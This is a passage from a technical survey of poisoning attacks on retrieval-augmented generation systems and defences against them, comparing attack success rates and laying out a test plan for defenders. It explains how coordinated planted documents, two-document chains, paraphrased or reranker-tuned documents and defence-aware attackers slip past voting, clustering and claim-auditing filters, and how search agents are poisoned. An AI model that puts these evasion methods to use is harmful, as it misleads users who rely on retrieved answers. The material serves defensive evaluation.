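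### When planted documents reach half of the retrieved set

Jiao and colleagues ran the clearest test of both systems against larger groups, using them as baselines for their clustering filter, GuardRAG. They gave each system ten documents, three or five of which came from the PoisonedRAG attack. The table shows how the attack success rate changed from three planted documents to five.

| Model and question set | No defence | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
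|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 32% → 30% | 30% → 33% | 16% → 46% |
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 22% → 40% | 24% → 30% | 14% → 37% |
| GPT-4o, MS MARCO | 22% → 23% | 27% → 37% | 20% → 40% |
| Llama-2-13B, HotpotQA | 74% → 77% | 33% → 62% | 18% → 48% |
| Llama-2-13B, Natural Questions | 68% → 80% | 30% → 76% | 14% → 30% |
| Llama-2-13B, MS MARCO | 72% → 87% | 20% → 72% | 12% → 42% |

With three planted documents, ReliabilityRAG had the lowest attack success rate in every row. With five, it did worse than no defence in two of the three tests with GPT-4o. On HotpotQA, it also answered 54% of questions correctly, compared with 73% for the undefended system.

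Five planted documents out of ten is outside both of ReliabilityRAG's guarantees, so some failures are expected. It probably did worse than no defence because it gave the model a more one-sided set of documents. GPT-4o avoided the false answer on about 70% of HotpotQA questions when given all ten documents, including the honest ones that contradicted the attack. If the five planted documents form the largest consistent set, ReliabilityRAG removes the documents that contradict them, so the model receives only the attacker's version.

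Clean documents also rarely contribute five votes, because some are irrelevant and give no answer. A planted group can therefore win the vote without making up half of the retrieved set. This is probably common, given how few relevant documents ordinary retrieval returned for the Natural Questions queries described earlier. Before relying on a vote, a defender should count how many documents in a clean retrieved set answer the question.

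Llama-2-13B was much easier to mislead when it read all the retrieved documents, and ReliabilityRAG still helped it when five documents were planted. When an attack is larger than a defence's guarantee covers, the defence may therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. An evaluation has to compare the defended system with the same system undefended.

### Questions that need more than one document

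HODOR, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose against InceptionRAG, takes a majority vote over answers from single documents. It lowered the attack's success rate on every question set they tried, but it caused what they call a "marked accuracy drop" on HotpotQA's multi-hop questions.

Isolating each document blocks false answers that depend on combining documents, but it also blocks correct answers that do. In the earlier *Frankenstein* example, one document names the author and another gives her birthplace. Neither is enough to answer the question alone, so the model abstains on both, and the correct answer gets no votes.

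Abstention can make an attack easier. If the model abstains on every genuine document, a single planted document that contains a complete false account, as AuthChain's documents do, wins the vote 1 to 0. In an ordinary system, the genuine documents might have outweighed it. A system that votes over single documents therefore needs a minimum number of votes as well as a majority.

### Answering from pairs

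One compromise is to have the model answer from each pair of documents separately and count each answer as a vote. Ten documents form 45 pairs. If two of the documents are planted, 17 pairs contain at least one of them and 28 contain neither. Only one pair contains both, so an attack that needs both planted documents gets only one vote.

The weakness is that an honest two-step chain may also be complete in only one pair. If no other pair produces an answer, the vote ties 1–1. An attacker who plants two documents for each step gets four complete pairs and wins 4–1.

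In the Halden Bridge example, voting over pairs of documents weakens the defence even though document c contains the whole honest answer. The five documents form ten pairs. Four combine an a document with a b document and produce "Denmark", and the four that include c produce "Norway". The other two pairs, {a1, a2} and {b1, b2}, produce no answer. The vote is tied, whereas a vote over single documents gave "Norway".

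Pairs also give redundant documents more influence. In the worst case, a planted document determines the answer of every pair that includes it. The table compares the two kinds of vote when every document that was not planted supports the correct answer.

| Planted documents among ten | Single documents: planted against honest | Pairs: containing a planted document against clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 9 to 36 |
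| 2 | 2 to 8 | 17 to 28 |
| 3 | 3 to 7 | 24 to 21 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 30 to 15 |

With ten retrieved documents, a vote over single documents can withstand four planted ones, but a vote over pairs can withstand only two and takes 45 runs of the model instead of ten.

RobustRAG also allows groups, but each document belongs to only one. Ten documents can form five groups of two, and two planted documents can affect at most two of those groups. This takes five runs, but each document is read with only one of the other nine. Because RobustRAG groups documents that are next to each other in the ranking, it would split most two-document chains, honest or false. Larger groups would keep more chains whole but leave fewer votes, and a single group of ten would be the same as having no defence.

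Shen and colleagues have a version of ReliabilityRAG for large retrieved sets that samples pairs of documents at random. In their tests, it drew 20 pairs from 50 documents, weighting each document 10% less than the one ranked above it, and then kept the largest consistent set of pairs. Few honest chains would survive this, because even the two highest-ranked documents would appear together in at least one of the 20 pairs only about 31% of the time. For the documents ranked first and tenth, the figure is about 15%. The method suits questions that many documents can answer separately.

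### Voting on each step

The system can also split the question into steps and vote on the answer to each one. For the *Frankenstein* question, it would first ask who wrote the book and then where Mary Shelley was born. A single document can answer each of these, so the model no longer has to read several documents together to answer a multi-hop question. The retriever can also fetch new documents for each step, which may bring in more evidence from unpoisoned documents.

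For the Halden Bridge, the first question is who designed it. Documents a1 and a2 name Karl Voss, while c names the true designer, so Voss wins by 2 to 1. The system then asks for the wrong person's birthplace, and the b documents supply "Denmark". With two more honest documents about the designer, the true name would win by 3 to 2, and the system would not ask about Voss's birthplace.

An attacker needs to win only one of these votes if honest documents supply the other steps, so the protection is only as strong as the step with the fewest honest documents. The method also relies on the model to split the question correctly, and a mistake in an early step carries over into every later one.

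### Blocking attention between documents

A system can also separate the documents inside the model. In an ordinary language model, each token can draw on all the text before it, so a planted document may affect how the model represents a legitimate document that comes later. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, block this with SDAG, which lets each document's tokens attend to earlier tokens in the same document and to the instructions, but not to other documents. The question and answer tokens can still attend to everything.

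This requires only a change to the attention mask, which specifies the tokens that each token can attend to, and no extra runs of the model. But the operator must control the mask, so this doesn't work with models available only through an outside company's API.

The table shows the attack success rate on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ten documents. The planted documents came from PoisonedRAG. RAGDefender filters out documents that closely resemble each other.

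| Planted documents | Ordinary attention | SDAG | RAGDefender | SDAG and RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 28% | 25% | 14% |
| 2 | 77% | 50% | 28% | 19% |
| 3 | 82% | 67% | 38% | 26% |

SDAG cut the attack's success by more than half with one planted document, but by less than a fifth with three. This fits its design, which prevents planted documents from distorting how the model reads honest ones. The answer still draws on every document, and nothing limits how much a group can contribute. Adding a filter to detect groups restored much of the lost protection.

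Preventing the false answer did not always produce the correct one. With three planted documents, the model answered only 10% of the questions correctly using SDAG alone, compared with 7% using ordinary attention. The filter raised accuracy to 21%, with or without SDAG.

SDAG probably offers less protection against chains, because the model can still attend to both a1 and b1 when it writes its answer and combine them. The same property should preserve honest multi-hop reasoning, and Dekel and colleagues found that SDAG was more accurate on HotpotQA than ordinary attention under attack. Each of their planted documents was meant to work alone, so the tests do not measure how well SDAG resists a chain. Accuracy also fell when there was no attack, though brief additional training restored it.

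### Passing on claims instead of documents

Another design keeps the raw documents away from the model that writes the answer. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, divide the work among four components, each of which uses a language model for its task:

- The extractor reads each document and turns it into short factual claims.
- The auditor compares the claims and rejects suspicious ones.
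- The gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
- The synthesizer writes the answer from the approved claims alone.

This separation exists because a model can notice a contradiction and still repeat the false claim. When Yu and colleagues told a model to check for contradictions and ignore suspicious text, the attack success rate fell only from 34% to 24%.

The auditor gives each claim a risk score,

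R = I × (1 − S)

where I is how much the answer changes without the claim, and S is the share of claims about the same subject in other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects claims that score above 0.65. A false claim in one document might have I = 0.9 and S = 0, for a score of 0.9, so the auditor rejects it.

A coordinated group defeats both parts of the score. Suppose four documents make the same false claim and one honest document contradicts it. Each false claim agrees with three of the other four claims, so S is 0.75. Even if I were still 0.9, the score would be only 0.225. But I is a single-removal score, so redundancy would bring the actual score close to zero. Meanwhile, the only honest source of a fact gets a high score.

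With one planted document, Cordon-MAS reduced the average attack success rate across five question sets from 27.5% to 2.1%. Yu and colleagues then planted documents that corroborated each other. These got past the auditor in 70.3% of cases and through the whole system in 63.3%, whereas planted claims that merely looked plausible got through the whole system in 16.7%.

In a separate test, the attacker planted five documents that presented the false answer as a correction of earlier beliefs. The auditor also used the model's own knowledge to judge whether a claim was plausible. With this defence, the attack's success rate fell from 62% to 26% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 10% to zero on Natural Questions. A plausibility check is likely to help most with widely known facts and least with a company's private files, which the model has not seen in training.

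These results are also imprecise. Most of the tests used 50 questions per set, and the success rate against Cordon-MAS on SciFact was 2.0% in one run and 26.5% in another with a different random sample. The much larger difference between single and corroborating documents is harder to attribute to chance.

Cordon-MAS has the same difficulty with multi-hop questions as a vote over single documents. Its extractor processes each document separately, so neither the auditor nor the gate receives a conclusion that depends on two of them. Without an attack, the system answered 60% of questions on average but only 40% on HotpotQA. Yu and colleagues leave extracting evidence from pairs of documents to future work, but that would face the same problem as voting on pairs, since a planted pair can be as consistent as a genuine one.

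### When to refuse

A system that can't find enough independent support for an answer can decline to give one. Yu and colleagues treat this as a correct output under attack rather than a failure. Their figures for questions without an attack make it possible to compare the costs:

| System | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | about 53% | about 47% | 0% |
| Cordon-MAS | about 49% | about 11% | 40% |

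Cordon-MAS gave slightly fewer correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. If a refusal counts as neutral, Cordon-MAS has better results whenever a wrong answer does at least about a ninth as much harm as a correct answer does good. That would be true of most medical or financial questions, but it might not be true of a search tool whose users check the sources themselves. A refusal also isn't neutral if the user has no other way to find the answer.

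A system that takes a vote among documents can use the earlier arithmetic to decide when to refuse. It sees only the retrieved set, which may already contain planted documents. If at most p of these replaced honest documents, restoring the honest ones would reduce the winner's lead by at most 2p. A system that answers only when the lead is greater than 2p therefore gives the answer that would have won without the attack. If X gets seven votes and Y gets one, the lead of six is large enough to tolerate two planted documents but not three.

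The defender has to choose p because it can't be calculated from the retrieved documents. A small p is reasonable when an attacker would find it hard to get several documents into the top ten, but not when the corpus accepts anonymous uploads. The rule also requires many relevant documents. Allowing for two planted documents requires at least five that support the answer, so the system would always refuse to answer a question about a fact that a company wiki states only once.

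The system should also refuse to answer when the votes are tied, when the only support comes from a single account that looks planted and the other documents contain no answer, or when one step of a multi-hop question lacks support. It can tell the user that the sources conflict or that the evidence is insufficient, and show the documents. Falling back on the model's memory is safer than trusting the documents only if the model is likely to have learned the relevant information in training.

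When a system refuses more often, an attacker can aim to cause refusals. With seven votes against one and p = 2, replacing a single X document reduces the lead to four, and the system refuses. One document can therefore block the correct answer, even though it can't make the system give the false one. Operators should record each refusal along with the competing answers. If an investigator later establishes that one of those answers is false, the record will contain the question and target answer needed to trace the documents behind it.

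## Testing a defence against coordinated documents

A defence that works against one poisoned document may fail against five. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that look for unusual patterns in the retriever's scores and make the system refuse to answer when they find one. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, each detector caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the target. With five, neither caught any of the 96 answers that contained it. A single planted passage probably scores well above the unpoisoned ones, whereas five can fill the retrieved set with similar scores.

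Tests on single documents are therefore weak evidence of how a defence handles groups, and some defences have only single-document results. Kumar and colleagues, for example, did not measure their multi-document protocol for ZKIP. The plan below starts with the number of planted documents and ends with an attacker who knows the defence.

### Four answers to each question

Testing a defence requires four answers to each question, from clean and poisoned documents, with and without the defence. The model, the question and the target answer stay the same across all four. Dahal and Xiong used this design and found that a defence can block some false answers while causing others. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, TrustRAG removed the target string from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others, so the number of answers containing it stayed at 60 out of 100.

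The rule for counting failures also affects the result. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers that had changed. The defence appeared to prevent 20 failures and introduce 20 new ones. Sixteen of the preventions were real, but only six of the new failures were. In the other 14, the answer mentioned the false claim but questioned or rejected it. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, TrustRAG had 11 failures and the undefended system had 35. People should check a sample of such judgements. In one audit of 95 outputs, the judge model's verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 64 of the 69 outputs it decided, but it marked the other 26 as uncertain.

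*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) shows how much test conditions can change an attack's reported success rate. PoisonedRAG's 97% success rate came from planting five documents and scoring answers by string matching. Qian planted one document per question, had GPT-4 judge the answers, and recorded a rate of 48.2%. The model and corpus also differed, so the change in scoring method explains only part of the gap.

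For every question, the tester should record whether the system gave the target answer, the correct answer, another wrong answer or a refusal. Otherwise, a system that refuses every question looks perfectly safe. The tester should also record running time. In Qian's tests, a combination of defences cut the success rate of a newer attack from 57.5% to 25.6% but made the system about six times slower.

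### From one planted document to a full retrieved set

The tester should plant one document, then two, and so on until planted documents are a majority of the retrieved set. *GPE* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, varies the share of poisoned evidence while keeping the claim and its correct label fixed, so any loss of accuracy comes from the poison and not from harder questions.

Testing beyond the point where poisoned documents form a majority is useful because *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) describes a coordinated attack that takes all ten places in the retrieved set. No vote among those documents can recover the true answer, so the best result is usually for the system to refuse to answer.

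The number of correct texts in the corpus also matters. In their 2025 benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences, Zhang and colleagues added five or 30 correct texts per question. The table compares PoisonedRAG with CorruptRAG-AK, an attack designed to make each planted text as effective as possible by itself. For each question, each attack planted five texts and the system retrieved five.

| Natural Questions corpus | PoisonedRAG: share of retrieved set | PoisonedRAG: success | CorruptRAG-AK: share of retrieved set | CorruptRAG-AK: success |
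|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 62% | 95% | 88% |
| Five correct texts added | 48% | 11% | 40% | 50% |
| 30 correct texts added | 19% | 3% | 17% | 20% |

With five correct texts added, CorruptRAG-AK held fewer places among the retrieved texts than PoisonedRAG but succeeded more than four times as often. A test should therefore include both weak and strong planted documents, because varying only their number would miss this difference.

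The benchmark probably overstates how much ordinary corroboration helps. Zhang and colleagues put the user's question at the start of each added text, which made those texts rank higher than most honest documents would. Retrieving up to 30 documents from the original corpus did little to weaken most attacks, because the extra documents were mostly irrelevant.

Five of the seven defences left PoisonedRAG's success rate on the original Natural Questions corpus at 57% or higher. RobustRAG reduced it to 31% and TrustRAG to 5%. These results are relevant to groups of documents because five planted texts nearly filled the retrieved set. But each text could work alone, so the benchmark provides little evidence about chains of texts that only work together.

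### Changing the form of support

The next step is to change how the planted documents depend on each other. For the Halden Bridge question, the tester could plant:

- four documents that each call Karl Voss the Danish-born designer
- a1 and b1, which form a simple chain
- a1, a2, b1 and b2, which form a duplicated chain
- a1 with several versions of b1, which leaves one weak link
- several hints that produce the answer only when enough of them appear together

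A defence that stops one of these groups may fail against another.

The tester should first confirm that each group works as intended without the defence. The duplicated chain has 16 subsets. The nine with at least one a document and at least one b document should produce "Denmark", and the other seven should not. This check is necessary because a supposed chain may contain a document that is enough on its own, as most of Dahal and Xiong's successful split attacks did.

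The tester also has to record which planted documents the system retrieved. If the retriever returns a1 and a2 but no b document, the attack fails even without a defence, so the tester should not count that failure as a success for the defence.

### Changing the wording and rank

Clustering filters find near-copies most easily, so the test should also include paraphrases and documents that give different reasons for the same false answer. The planted documents should appear at the top of the retrieved set in some trials, at the bottom in others, and scattered among clean documents in the rest. Pereira and colleagues record the rank of the highest planted document and the gap between its score and that of the best clean document. This helps to separate attacks that fail at retrieval from those that fail because the model doesn't adopt the false answer.

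Tests should use the whole retrieval system, including any reranker. A reranker is a model that reads the question together with each candidate document and chooses which candidates the generator sees. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a reranker to choose five documents from 100. They trained it only on honest documents. They also added the user's question to every candidate, so planted documents that repeat the question lost that advantage.

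On Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, the reranker reduced PoisonedRAG's share of the retrieved documents from 91% to 24% and its success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%. Yang and colleagues then wrote documents designed to rank highly with rerankers. With five of these documents per question, the attack succeeded 63.0% of the time when the attacker had no access to the reranker and 72.2% when the attacker did. A single document succeeded 58.6% of the time, compared with 34.8% for five PoisonedRAG documents.

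RobustRAG lowered the stronger attack's success rate from 72.2% to 69.2%, and TrustRAG lowered it to 48.0%. Answering 100 questions took 3.4 minutes without either defence, 25.3 with RobustRAG and 16.8 with TrustRAG. An operator who already uses a reranker should therefore compare a new defence with the reranker alone, using attacks that the reranker fails to stop.

### Clean questions that a defence might spoil

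Some clean questions should have true answers that many honest documents support, to test whether a filter mistakes agreement for an attack. In the 2025 benchmark, TrustRAG often deleted every retrieved text even when all of them were honest. In most of the settings where its accuracy without an attack fell below an ordinary system's, the gap was more than 20 percentage points. The loss was especially clear on the corpora with added correct texts.

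Clean multi-hop questions can show how much accuracy a defence loses by answering from each document in isolation, and questions about facts that appear in only one document can show how much a single-removal filter loses. Private or recent facts are best for all of these tests, because they are unlikely to be in the model's training data.

Short factual answers make grading easier. Dahal and Xiong could not tell how much TrustRAG reduced accuracy, because their judge could not grade 147 of its 200 answers to clean HotpotQA questions as correct or incorrect.

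### Rival attackers

Several attackers may target the same question, especially one about an election or a popular product. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran repeated contests among seven attack methods. In each contest, two or more attackers promoted different false answers. The researchers rotated these answers among the attackers so that no method benefited from having an easier answer to promote.

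The version of PoisonedRAG with access to the retriever succeeded 84.2% of the time alone but only 12.3% of the time against rival attacks. The success rate of GASLITE, the strongest method, fell from 87.2% to 57.7%. Competition also changed the rankings. AdvDecoding succeeded 49.0% of the time alone, compared with 73.8% for PoisonedRAG without retriever access, but outperformed it when the two competed directly.

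These lower rates do not mean that users received more correct answers, because they may have received a different attacker's planted answer instead. A defender should count the planted answers from all attackers together and report correct answers separately. Rival groups are also a useful test of any defence that, like GuardRAG, removes only one group per question.

### An attacker who knows the defence

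The last attack in the plan should target the defence itself, and the test report has to state what this attacker knows. In *RAGSentinel* (2026), for example, the stronger attacker knows the filter's whole procedure but cannot access the separate model the filter uses to examine documents or see which documents the filter removes.

The attack should exploit the defence's main assumption. The planted documents should be dispersed if the defence is a clustering filter, as in Jiao and colleagues' tests of GuardRAG. They should corroborate each other if the defence checks claims across documents, as in Yu and colleagues' test of Cordon-MAS.

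Disguising documents can also make them less persuasive, so the tester should run the adapted attack on the undefended system first. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* ran this check on 72 test items. One adapted attack failed on ten items where the ordinary attack succeeded, and succeeded on none where the ordinary attack failed. McNemar's test, which compares two conditions using only the items on which their results differ, gave a p-value of 0.002.

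However, the adapted attack had produced no poison for eight of those ten items. On the 32 items it could attack, the p-value was 0.50. Without this check, its failures to produce poison could have looked like evidence for the defence. None of the adapted attacks outperformed the ordinary one, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the defence would withstand a capable attacker who knows how it works.

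### Measuring whether the whole group is neutralised

Papers on filters often report recall per document, which can be misleading when documents are planted as a group. Suppose a filter removes each planted document independently with 80% probability. The chance that it removes all five members of a group is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so at least one survives in about 67% of cases. If the documents redundantly support the same false answer, one survivor may be enough to produce it. Removing all five in 95% of cases would require a recall of about 99% per document.

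Real filters rarely make independent errors, so a filter with a given recall can be useful or almost useless. For example, a filter with 80% recall on groups of five leaves one document per group on average. If it removes either all or none of the documents in each group, only 20% of groups have any left, but if it always leaves exactly one, every group does.

Jiao and colleagues report that on MS MARCO, GuardRAG removed 87% of the poisoned documents from a version of PoisonedRAG tuned to the retriever, but the attack still succeeded on 10% to 20% of questions, depending on the model. If GuardRAG had missed documents independently of one another, at least one would have survived in about half of the groups. It removes documents as a group, so its misses are probably concentrated in fewer groups.

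Breaking one step is enough to stop a chain, so a defence does not always have to remove every planted document. The figures in the table apply when errors are independent and recall is 80%.

| Planted group | Chance that every document is removed | Chance that the target answer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Five redundant documents | 33% | 33% |
| Duplicated chain of four | 41% | 87% |
| Simple chain of two | 64% | 96% |

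The most useful measure of a filter is the share of cases in which the planted documents it misses can no longer produce the target answer. To test this, the tester can give the model only those documents and ask the question again. This is stricter than checking the final answer, because legitimate documents may outweigh the remaining planted ones in one test but be missing in another. For a system that takes a vote instead of removing documents, the final answer is the appropriate measure.

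### What zero successes can show

A defence that stops every attack in a small test may still fail regularly. If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all n attacks in a test fail, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is the rate at which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. This limit is about 8.7% for 33 attacks and 1.6% for 190, the smallest and largest numbers of attackable questions in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 attacks without a success.

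If an attack is weak, zero successes against a defended system may not show that the defence helped. An attack that succeeds 7% of the time on an undefended system has about a 9% chance of failing 33 times in a row. The tester therefore needs attacks that often succeed without the defence.

The formula also requires independent trials. Dahal and Xiong used 100 questions per test, and each group of ten shared planted passages, so one ineffective set of passages could affect ten results. If no attack succeeded on 100 independent questions, the upper limit would be 3.0%. If the questions in each group always had the same outcome, there would be only ten independent trials, and the limit would be 26%. Dahal and Xiong allowed for this by resampling whole groups to calculate their confidence intervals.

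### Newer models and repeated searches

Many of these results come from older models. The 2025 benchmark used GPT-4o-mini by default and compared ten models, the newest of them from early 2025. Yang and colleagues tested open models from 2023 and 2024. Jiao and colleagues included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from 2025. With GuardRAG in place, GPT-5 was not consistently harder to mislead than GPT-4o. On MS MARCO, the basic PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 6% of the time with GPT-5 and 2% with GPT-4o, while the version tuned to the retriever succeeded 10% of the time with GPT-5 and 13% with GPT-4o. Defenders should repeat the tests with the model they use, and again whenever they replace it.

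*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) also found that when AI agents looked for security flaws, those using newer models resisted some false claims from a planted write-up but still accepted others. The results suggest that resistance also depends on whether an agent has access to evidence that could disprove the claim.

A RAG system's design can matter as much as its model. In the 2025 benchmark, texts planted for a basic RAG system also worked against many of the six more elaborate designs tested. One exception was FLARE, which searches only when the model's confidence in its answer is low. This helps with well-known facts but offers little protection for private ones, because the model has to look those up.

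Deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report, need further tests. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) altered the search results that three open systems received, without changing the live web. They separately measured how often the planted text reached the agent, how often the report cited the altered page, and how often the report mentioned the product or other item that the text promoted.

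When the search engine returned planted text to the agent, altering one page led to a mention in 38–51% of reports. Altering several pages raised this to 42–62%, so extra pages added fairly little. Blocking user-generated content stopped the attack but made the reports worse, and simple detectors did not reliably find the planted text. The researchers could not run the full attack on commercial agents from OpenAI and Google, because that would have required planting text on the live web.

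A removal test also has to account for repeated searching. *FORGE* (2026) describes how one false document found early can alter an agent's research plan and lead to searches that return more poisoned documents. Deleting the first document from the final evidence leaves the others in place. The tester has to block it from the start and rerun the whole agent several times, because the agent's searches may differ between runs.
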